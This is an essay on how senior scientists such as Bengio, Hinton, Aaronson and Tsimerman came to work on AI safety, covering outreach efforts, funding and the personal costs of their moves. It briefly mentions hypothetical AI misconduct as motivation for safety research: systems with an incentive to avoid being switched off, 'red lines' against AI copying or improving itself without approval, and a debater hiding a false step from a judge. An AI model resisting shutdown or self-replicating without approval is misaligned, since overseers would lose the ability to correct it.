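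Real projects are harder to divide than in this calculation. Ten groups with a tenth of the money each might all be unable to afford an experiment on a large model, and their agendas might all fail for the same reason. The calculation is most relevant to the early stages, when cheaper experiments can still rule out a bad idea. One such experiment would be to retrain an existing language model with Bengio's method. Canada and Germany could pay for that first and make funding for the more expensive computing depend on how reviewers from outside LawZero judge the result. They could also give part of the money to independent groups that try to reproduce the result or break the guardrail.

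In the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper, expert reviewers judged the same manuscript far more favourably when it carried a laureate's name. Ministers are probably at least as susceptible to this bias, and they are less able to check the mathematics. Anonymous review wouldn't help much, because anyone who knew the subject would know who was behind a proposal for Scientist AI. Milestones agreed in advance would help more, because a system that missed them would have failed regardless of who designed it.

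LawZero also has to be able to continue without its founder. Bengio is in his sixties, and he is its scientific director, chairs the Safety Report, advises other programmes and campaigns in public. Ramadori, who used to run a company that made AI for managing buildings, could keep the organisation going, but he couldn't replace Bengio's scientific judgement or his influence with ministers. CHAI depends less on Russell because its professors have their own posts and research, so they could carry on if he retired. LawZero may need a second scientific leader with the authority to abandon Scientist AI if the experiments go badly. That decision could be hard for someone whose colleagues joined to work on Bengio's idea.

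## Recruiting eminent scientists on purpose

Field-building is work to bring people, money and institutions into a research field. Since about 2014, field-builders in AI safety have tried to recruit well-known scientists through conferences, grants and private meetings, and some have wanted to offer them millions of dollars. They have collected many signatures on public statements, but it is much harder to find an eminent scientist who changed research direction because someone set out to persuade them.

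The strategy assumes that once someone persuades a famous scientist that advanced AI could be dangerous, colleagues will stop treating the subject as science fiction, students will feel safe choosing it for a doctorate, and funders will pay for those students. It also assumes that the newcomers will then do work that makes AI safer.

Each step can fail. A scientist may follow the argument and carry on as before, as Bengio did after reading Russell's book. Colleagues may respect the scientist's change of mind but keep their own opinion, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests they did after Hinton left Google. New students and funding may go to whatever is easiest to publish. If persuasion, respectability, growth and useful work each had a 50% chance, all four would succeed in about one attempt in 16. Those odds would be attractive if an attempt took only a few conversations, but much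 less so if it cost several million dollars.

### The 2015 conference in Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 people in San Juan for a long weekend. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a talk without the speaker's permission. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific committee, with Russell, Tegmark and Peter Norvig of Google.

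The organisers arranged the programme to reach the alarming topics gradually. It began with the labour market, moved on to when human-level AI might arrive, and left questions about machines' goals until four o'clock on Sunday, when Musk and Bostrom spoke about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky then sat on a panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg and the novelist Vernor Vinge. During long breaks on the beach, people who had only read each other's work, or dismissed it, had time to talk.

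The open letter on robust and beneficial AI came out a week later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 early signers, including the president of the main American AI society and Microsoft's research director. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun also signed. LeCun could sign the letter because doing so didn't require believing that AI might kill people.

The conference is weak evidence about whether such events persuade scientists, because many guests were worried before they came. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then young researchers, attended and later became influential in AI safety, but they were already interested. More plausibly, the organisers made it easier for established researchers to associate themselves publicly with the subject, and they received Musk's funding at the right moment.

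Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in San Juan, drew a different conclusion and helped found OpenAI that December. They might have done so without the conference, but a person who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous can decide that it is safest to build it first.

### Grants, dialogues and open calls

A funder can also pay an established laboratory to work on AI safety. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave US$2.4 million over four years to Bengio's institute in Montreal for technical research on risks from advanced AI. The grant put the topic inside one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories, but Bengio redirected his own research only in 2023, two years after the grant period ended. This suggests that money and familiarity with the topic were not enough to change his direction.

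The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still makes smaller grants of this kind. USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) describes a US$400,000 grant for three professors with backgrounds in automation, optimisation and reinforcement learning, who plan to develop mathematical guardrails. None of them is famous, and the grant will be worthwhile if their guardrails work, even if no colleague follows them into AI safety.

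Bengio and Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England in October 2023 with two senior Chinese computer scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Further meetings followed in Venice and in Shanghai, where Hinton took part.

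The Dialogues mostly bring together people who are already concerned, so most participants don't need persuading. Their advantage is that officials in Beijing can hear about loss of control from a Chinese scientist they already trust. It is hard to say whether this has changed Chinese policy, because governments seldom disclose whom they listened to. The red lines had no means of enforcement, and a scientist's signature doesn't commit a company in either country.

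In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an open call with a research agenda that set out separate problems for complexity theorists, economists, cryptographers, cognitive scientists and others. A complexity theorist, for example, could study whether a judge with limited time can catch a more capable debater who hides one false step in a very long argument. Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, another Turing Award winner, joined the advisory board, but applicants didn't need to be famous. The first round funded about 60 projects.

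This approach reverses the usual order of recruitment by letting an expert start with a familiar kind of problem and decide later how worried to be about AI. But people may choose the problem closest to their old work and never get to the difficult part of alignment.

### What persuades ordinary researchers

The best data on outreach come from conversations with working researchers, few of them eminent. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and acquaintances recommended the other five. In the interviews, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. *“AI Risk Discussions” website* announced the release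 of 83 of the transcripts.

The researchers were split on both arguments. Some expected ordinary testing to catch the problems, and others thought designers wouldn't choose such objectives. Of the 55 whom Gates asked about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more first, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Many of the others thought it was someone else's job.

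Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is roughly a dozen people for less than 100 hours of conversation, which is little time per person even if half of them would have acted anyway. But they were reporting to the person who had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and the new things they did could have been small. Oddly, none of those who took action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

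Researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have more highly cited work and to come from higher-ranked universities. This gives some support to approaching prominent people, though Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. Researchers almost never worried about human-level AI unless they believed it would eventually arrive.

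Gates also tested written material and recorded talks. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), about 28 researchers who had published machine learning papers rated eight introductions to AI safety on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The finding that researchers prefer technical texts by other machine learning researchers comes from this small study, not from the 97 interviews.

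Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, ranked first with essays about how larger AI systems can behave in new ways. Russell, by far the most famous of the eight, ranked fifth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith ranked last with a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI. Participants complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

Participants knew who wrote each text, so Russell's name evidently couldn't make up for a text they liked less. The exact ranking deserves little weight. On liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 out of 7 and Gates's own talk 5.4, a gap that could easily be chance. All participants also read the texts in the same order, starting with Russell and Bowman, so an early text could have affected how they rated later ones. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the low scores, since Gates's talk came second to last and Carlsmith's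 came near the beginning.

A bigger problem for recruiters is that people can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. A recruiter who hands out the most popular text may attract people who agree with a milder view than the recruiter's own.

### Five million dollars for a genius

By 2022, people on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had repeatedly suggested hiring Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006. One proposal was to offer him, or anyone of his rank, US$5 million to work on AI safety for a year. It allowed for contracts as short as three months and payments of up to US$1 billion.

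That June a LessWrong user called P. posted a draft email to Tao and asked readers for objections before sending it. One reader found it pushy, since Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's opinion of what was urgent. Another warned that every clumsy approach makes eminent people less patient with the subject, and recommended going through someone Tao already listened to. P. dropped the plan after hearing that a better-placed person would try. There is no public sign that Tao took up alignment.

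Yudkowsky had said he would gladly pay Tao, but his advisers told him that nobody can pay people at that level to work on problems that bore them. A commenter with a background in mathematics disagreed, pointing out that Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the problem of packing spheres as densely as possible in 24 dimensions, had left MIT for a hedge fund and that Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. These cases show that top mathematicians will leave academic jobs, though the commenter couldn't say how much of the attraction was money.

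Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the money would attract the wrong talent. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that geniuses become visible in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad. They may do much worse without that feedback, and they chose fields where talent is easy to recognise even if humanity needed them elsewhere. He adds that a given genius probably lacks whatever unusual ability alignment requires, simply because that ability is rare. Newcomers wouldn't know where the real difficulties are, and funders couldn't tell whether their work was any good.

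He made a partial exception for very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties. He had slightly more hope for promising to pay well for good work after it is done. That would help funders avoid bad bets, but someone would still have to judge the work, and his own complaint was that the field can't recognise progress. It would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid for years, such as tenured professors.

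Aaronson's experience supports the point about feedback. He settled on watermarking because he could apply a theorem to it, but watermarking is far from the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Christiano moved from quantum computing to AI safety while still a student, and helped develop a training method that every major AI company adopted. He fits Yudkowsky's exception, but two cases are too few to show that age or fame made the difference.

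The argument also depends on what else the money could buy. If a funder had few good alternatives, even a small chance of Tao finding something that nobody else could find might justify spending US$5 million. But the same sum would pay for 12 grants like the one at USC, with three professors each. Yudkowsky doesn't object to moving theorists into alignment in large numbers. In the surviving world he imagines, half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead, and started much earlier.

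### Mathematicians begin to move

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes a machine learning professor who compared the hire to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The day after the announcement, Tsimerman told a reporter that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

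He soon changed the plan. In September he and Andrew Critch, of Russell's centre at Berkeley, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, and that its first research semester begins in January 2027. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that it wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring AI's risks.

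It is close to the experiment Yudkowsky advised against, but larger and with volunteers. Tsimerman answers in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and reproducibly. He also told New Scientist that he would like tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until other conditions hold, but admitted that this is far easier to say than to do (Qubit, *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol*, 2026). The institute will bypass academic peer review to publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. That makes sense if time is short, but it removes one of the few ways for outsiders to tell good work from bad.

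Mathematicians' interest in AI safety had been growing before Tsimerman's medal. In 2023, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* set out a funding area for the subject at the British research agency ARIA. In late 2025, the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* offered a six-week programme for mathematicians who wanted to contribute. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026 to discuss their profession's future. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) includes AI safety among the aims of the partnerships they want with industry and government. The subject has become respectable but is not central, since it appears in one of the report's seven main recommendations and none of the five working groups was about it.

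Many more mathematicians may be moving the other way. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mid-2026 post by an academic mathematician, describes senior colleagues leaving for AI companies without having spent five minutes considering the risk of extinction. The author had persuaded about 20 personal acquaintances that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%, by saying so when the subject came up and recommending a book. The author doubted that this would work on strangers, because the conversations depended on trust and sometimes on keeping people from changing the subject.

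The main aim was to stop these colleagues from speeding up AI, and recruiting them to alignment was only a "stretch goal". Several people who replied doubted that newcomers could find the problems that matter. A working mathematician agreed that many of the problems are either badly defined or too hard to make progress on. One reader recalled that Yudkowsky's institute used to tell people alignment was more of a maths problem than a programming problem, and then mostly gave up on solving its own technical agenda in time. As a practical remedy, Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, offered a collection he had just published of over 100 pages of open problems in eight research areas, generated by Claude and GPT. The same small group of experts, whose time is already short, would have to judge whether these problems are good.

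### Did outreach move Hinton and Bengio, or did ChatGPT?

| Scientist | Earlier contact with AI safety | What changed before the move | What outreach probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Knew Yudkowsky's circle from about 2005; had taught Christiano | GPT-3, then an approach from OpenAI | Determined when he moved |
| Hinton | Signed the 2015 letter | New language models | Perhaps encouraged him to speak publicly |
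| Bengio | Signed the 2015 letter; attended a follow-up conference in 2017; received a safety grant; read Russell's book | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Supplied arguments he later used |
| Tsimerman | Wrote a 2025 paper with Critch on ways AI could kill everyone | ChatGPT, then AI solutions to open problems | Gave him a partner for the institute |
| LeCun | Signed the 2015 letter; attended the 2017 conference | The same chatbots | No visible effect |

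Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all heard the safety argument by 2015, but none of them redirected his work because of it for more than seven years. Hinton and Bengio then did so within months of ChatGPT's release. The new models were clearly the reason for the timing. Tsimerman had similarly long been sceptical of AI, and trying ChatGPT in 2022 changed his mind, according to Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026).

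The earlier outreach may still have helped by preparing Hinton and Bengio to see a danger in ChatGPT. Other AI experts offer a rough comparison. Field found that many of them have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and the chatbots alone didn't raise experts' median estimate of the chance of disaster in 2023. Perhaps a researcher needs both the argument and a machine that makes it urgent. Gates's interviews fit this explanation, since people who didn't expect human-level AI seldom worried about it, and reasoning about its goals wouldn't matter to them. But Hinton and Bengio differ from the average researcher in many other ways, and LeCun remained unconvinced despite having both the argument and the machine.

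Aaronson is the clearest success of deliberate recruitment. OpenAI wanted someone with his expertise, asked him directly and offered him a job when he was already half persuaded. The campaign to reach Tao lacked nearly all of these conditions.

The new institute could collect better evidence than these recollections by asking its first recruits, before they start in January, who talked to them about AI safety, when, and what finally made them apply. It would then have answers from dozens of people before their stories became tidier with time.

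## What the scientists gave up

None of the five best-known senior scientists who moved to AI safety gave up their livelihood to do so. Hinton left a part-time job at the age when he had planned to retire, and the others remained professors. Bengio seems to have given up the most, mainly time and peace of mind.

| | Post and income | Previous research | Time | Standing among colleagues | Friendships and peace of mind |
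|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Left a half-time post at Google | Little, as he already found technical work hard | A flood of requests to speak | Open disagreement with LeCun, but a Nobel Prize after the move | Some regret, no guilt |
| Bengio | Gave up two directorships, kept his professorship | Stopped trying to close the gap with human intelligence, kept some methods | Most of his working life since 2023 | Open disagreement with LeCun, but still highly cited | Distress in 2023, more hope by 2026 |
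| Russell | Kept his chair | Continued some of it | A research centre to run | Further honours | Little on record |
| Tegmark | Kept his chair | Left most of cosmology | A nonprofit to run | Hard to judge | Little on record |
| Aaronson | Took leave to work at OpenAI | Slowed his quantum computing work | Two years, mostly | Lost some credit for his watermark | Little on record |

### Posts and income

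In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton said he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway". He had also told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator that technical work was getting harder. His wish to talk freely to the New York Times on 1 May affected only when he left. The first reports said he had quit in order to speak freely, which made his departure look like a sacrifice. He had been a vice president and engineering fellow, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, but he worked half-time, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey E Hinton*.

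Geoffrey Hinton could afford to leave Google, which had paid US$44 million in 2013 for the company he founded with two students, according to Prakash. He may have given up a few more years of part-time salary. He also lost an insider's view of Google's unreleased models, which is a disadvantage for someone who makes forecasts about AI.

Bengio gave up two directorships in one week of March 2025. On the 25th, *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (IVADO, 2025) announced his move to an advisory role at IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. Three days later Mila, the institute he had founded, announced the same change there (Mila, 2025). Bengio said his safety work took a great deal of time and was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of a director. He kept his professorship, his research chair and dozens of graduate students.

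Bengio soon had administrative duties again, because LawZero opened a little over two months after he handed over Mila, with him as its president and scientific director. But Mila had been central to his life for nearly ten years, and handing it over was probably a bigger loss than anything Hinton gave up at Google.

Russell and Tegmark kept their salaries and job security, and OpenAI may well have paid Aaronson more than his university did. Tenure exists partly to let professors take up unpopular subjects, as these professors did. Most employees of AI companies don't have tenure, so when Bengio urged them in October 2026 to leave their jobs, he was asking many of them to risk more income than he had risked. His advice may still be right, but this difference may help explain why so few follow it.

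### Old research and reputation

Tegmark changed his research the most. He published mainly on cosmology until the mid-2010s and has published mostly on machine learning since then. Not all of the new work is about safety. In 2024, for example, his group introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a neural network design that attracted wide attention as a tool for science.

Russell's publications show more continuity. Before he founded CHAI, he spent years on software that detects nuclear tests from seismic signals. He and David Moore published a new method for this in 2017, the year after the centre opened. Much of his safety research also extends his earlier work on how machines should act under uncertainty, so he could use most of what he knew.

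Aaronson lost some of the credit that academics usually get by publishing first, because he was working inside a company and others rediscovered parts of his watermark before he had published a paper on it.

None of this seriously damaged the scientists' reputations. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and received a major research award from the international AI conference IJCAI in 2022. LawZero (2025) announced in October that Bengio was the first living researcher to reach a million citations on Google Scholar. Most of those citations must be to work from before 2023, so they show that colleagues still use his methods but don't show whether those colleagues share his fears.

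Fortune (2024) compared Hinton's worries with J. Robert Oppenheimer's torment over the atomic bomb. But the US government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, whereas Hinton won a Nobel Prize 17 months after he began warning about AI.

The prize brought Hinton a larger audience. According to the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024), strangers began asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant announced over the intercom that he was on board. He was also invited to join a webinar with Nobel Peace Prize laureates on whether AI should help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Hinton expected the prize to "make people take me more seriously" about AI risk. He became an adviser to a University of Toronto institute whose researchers include Roger Grosse, the colleague who had persuaded him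 to go public.

### What changing fields usually costs

Most scientists who change fields fare less well. *The pivot penalty in research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (Nature, 2025), measured the effect across millions of papers. They scored each paper by how much the mix of journals it cited differed from the mix its authors had cited before, from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. A physicist who used to take 80% of her references from physics journals and 20% from machine learning journals, and then reversed the proportions, would score about 0.53.

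About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work ranked among the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant papers. This may be because scientists change topics when their old work is going badly, so Hill and colleagues also studied scientists whom outside events had pushed or drawn into new areas. Papers about COVID-19 received many citations during the pandemic, but scientists who came to the subject from distant fields still did worse than those from nearby ones.

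An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study wrote in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the researchers had paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction. The reviewer also questioned their use of journals to measure how far scientists had moved, and suggested that the rewards of a change might come later than the study could detect.

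*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage even when applying to doctoral programmes. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work. The disadvantage at admission seems to shrink by about three-quarters if one of the applicant's referees publishes in the new field. This suggests that professors like Russell and Bengio, who publish on AI safety and whose references are influential, can make it easier for their students to move into the field.

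In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied people much more like the senior entrants. They compared 47 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, with 43 highly cited contenders who had won other major prizes. Luck helped decide who won the medal, because it is awarded only every four years and only to people aged 40 or under. According to an obituary quoted in the paper, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later.

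The medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year before the medal. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by 24% relative to the contenders', and they became less likely to produce very highly cited work. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were in areas far from the ones they were known for. That share later rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

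Borjas and Doran estimated how much of the decline came from this exploration:

- After allowing for other differences, the medal raised the share of papers in distant areas by about 15 percentage points. For someone who writes four papers a year, that is 0.6 papers.
- Each of these papers took about 0.2 years longer to prepare.
- The extra time was therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years, or 12% of every year, which is about half of the 24% decline.

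The rest may have come from more leisure or other commitments. The count may also miss some of the winners' work, since the data come from a mathematics database that might not include papers in other disciplines.

Stephen Smale's career shows why a fall in output can be worthwhile. After proving a famous theorem about spaces with many dimensions, he began to study oscillators such as pendulums and springs. This work helped to found chaos theory, though a young physicist had thought it absurd for a great mathematician. Smale's reputation protected him while he was learning, and any eminent scientist who turns to AI safety would have the same protection. Jacob Tsimerman, who moved to AI safety immediately after winning the Fields Medal, is an extreme case of this pattern.

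Citations are a poor measure of work on a neglected danger because few people are there to cite it. If 1% of the researchers in a field each cite a paper once, it gets six citations in a field of 600 people and 600 in a field of 60,000. Hill and colleagues compared papers within the same field and year, but a database would probably count a paper on AI safety as computer science and so compare it with papers on far more popular topics. Citation counts also leave out any accidents the work prevented. Still, newcomers may also get fewer citations because their work is worse, and working on a neglected subject wouldn't excuse that.

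### What mainstream AI lost when Bengio left

Bengio had spent over two years on a new training method that he hoped would let neural networks reason deliberately. Few people were better placed to make it work, so his move to AI safety might have slowed progress toward human-level AI.

Others soon reached much the same goal with a different method. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and an account of its training. Both companies had far more computing power than a university laboratory. Bengio might have found a better or more efficient method, but mainstream AI researchers did not need his work to make this advance.

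Hinton said in December 2025 that if he had never worked on AI, it "might have been delayed a week or two", as Sun (2025) reports in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*. If 50 years of Hinton's work brought AI forward by two weeks, then three and a half years of similar work by Bengio would bring it forward by about a day. Hinton is probably too modest, but even if the true figure were 50 times as high, the loss would be only seven weeks of progress. Bengio's work in recent years probably also makes less difference than his early work did, because many more people now work on neural networks.

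The gap left by a scientist who moved to AI safety may have been harder to fill in less crowded fields. In his essay on confronting AI risk, Bengio recalls that he had also worked on biomedical research, drug discovery, climate change and bias in AI systems. Companies have less reason to replace a leading scientist who stops working on climate change than one who stops working on AI reasoning.

Bengio continued some of his old work. Scientist AI draws on his earlier GFlowNets, and he still trains students at Mila. Mila filled his post permanently in just over five months. The new director, Hugo Larochelle, had run Google's AI laboratory in Montreal, according to Mila, and had studied under Bengio, according to BetaKit.

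Since 2023 Bengio has believed that nobody knows how to control human-level AI, so by his own standard, any delay he caused in its development was a benefit.

### Peace of mind

In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio later wrote that he had never said that. He had said it was emotionally hard for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something good for society. He told TIME it was like hearing, after a life of acting well, that you had been building a bomb.

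He often thought of his grandson, who was then 20 months old, and sometimes wished he could push these thoughts away. Besides worrying about the future, he had to question whether his career had been worthwhile, which someone who had only read about the danger would not have had to do.

Changing his mind seems to have distressed Bengio, while the new work probably helped. In his October 2026 letter, he writes that leaving his children's and grandchildren's future to chance was "unbearable". By the time he wrote it, he had a laboratory and a plan, and was more confident than ever that people could keep AI under control. But he still wondered whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to earlier warnings.

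There is little evidence that any of the five lost friends. In 2023 Bengio wrote that he disagreed strongly with colleagues he considered rational and humane, and he complained about how polarising social media had become, but he did not mention a broken friendship. His later appeal to former students to leave their employers could strain some relationships, since it implies that those who stay are doing harm.

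### Regret and responsibility

In May 2023 headlines, including the one on Prakash's article, said that Hinton regretted his life's work, but his own statements have been milder. He later told Lazarus that he didn't "really have regrets", because the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time even if it turned out badly. In December 2024 he said that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

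A year later, Hinton told the interviewer whom Sun quotes that there are two kinds of regret. People feel guilty regret when they have done something they knew was wrong. Hinton doesn't feel that kind, but he is sorry that AI is coming so fast that people may not have time to learn to live with it.

Hinton said in the same conversation that he "wasn't very aware of the risks" when he helped to develop AI. That may be true of the 1980s, but it understates what he knew later. He signed the 2015 open letter. When Nick Bostrom asked him that year why he kept working on AI if he expected governments to abuse it, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", as Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the New Yorker. He gives a more convincing explanation in his Nobel interview, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, where he says he had always thought superintelligence was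 so far away that people could worry about it later. The mistake was understandable, since most of his colleagues made it too, but he knew there was something to worry about.

Bengio is harder on himself, saying he avoided the arguments because he couldn't bear the conclusion. If he remembers this correctly, he was more at fault than someone who had never heard them, because he chose not to look at the risk.

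Hinton's best-known defence is that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He has said that a large number of people developed AI together and that his absence would have delayed it by a week or two. But in the Nobel interview he says that almost everyone in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense and he persisted anyway. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if so few people believed in the idea, losing one of the most determined could have delayed it by years. The first is more plausible for the 2010s, when companies were competing to hire neural network researchers, and the second for the 1980s.

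The argument that somebody else would have done the same work is a weak defence against blame, even if it is true. Each of the thousands of people who built modern AI could make it, and then nobody would be responsible for what they did together. A burglar is still guilty if another burglar would have robbed the same house. The argument is more useful to someone deciding what to do next. A researcher who would be replaced within a week by someone equally good can't slow AI down much by resigning, though there may be other reasons to leave.

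If Hinton was easy to replace, he also deserves less credit, and he seems to accept that. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski, who invented one of the prizewinning methods with him, agreed to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel. Sejnowski declined his half of Hinton's share, so they used it to set up a prize in his name for young researchers with wild theories about the brain. Hinton gave the other half to an organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to produce safe drinking water.

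People can owe help without having done anything wrong. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian still has to stop and call an ambulance. Hinton can therefore deny guilt and still have a duty to work on the dangers of AI, especially since he made money and won prizes by helping to develop it.

But thousands of other people also helped to build AI, and most of them could do little about its dangers. Eminent scientists can do more because they understand the technology and officials listen to them, and that is a better reason to expect something of them. It also applies to Aaronson, who had no part in inventing language models. And it limits what anyone can ask of Hinton, who at 77 told Zhao that he was a bit old for research and saw warning people as his mission.

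LeCun helped build the same technology, but he sees no serious danger, so he can hardly feel a duty to work on it. He does have a duty to check that he is right, because other people would suffer if he were wrong. The people who run and staff the frontier developers have a more direct responsibility than any of the three pioneers, because they can still decide what to train next, while Hinton can't take back a method he published in 1986.
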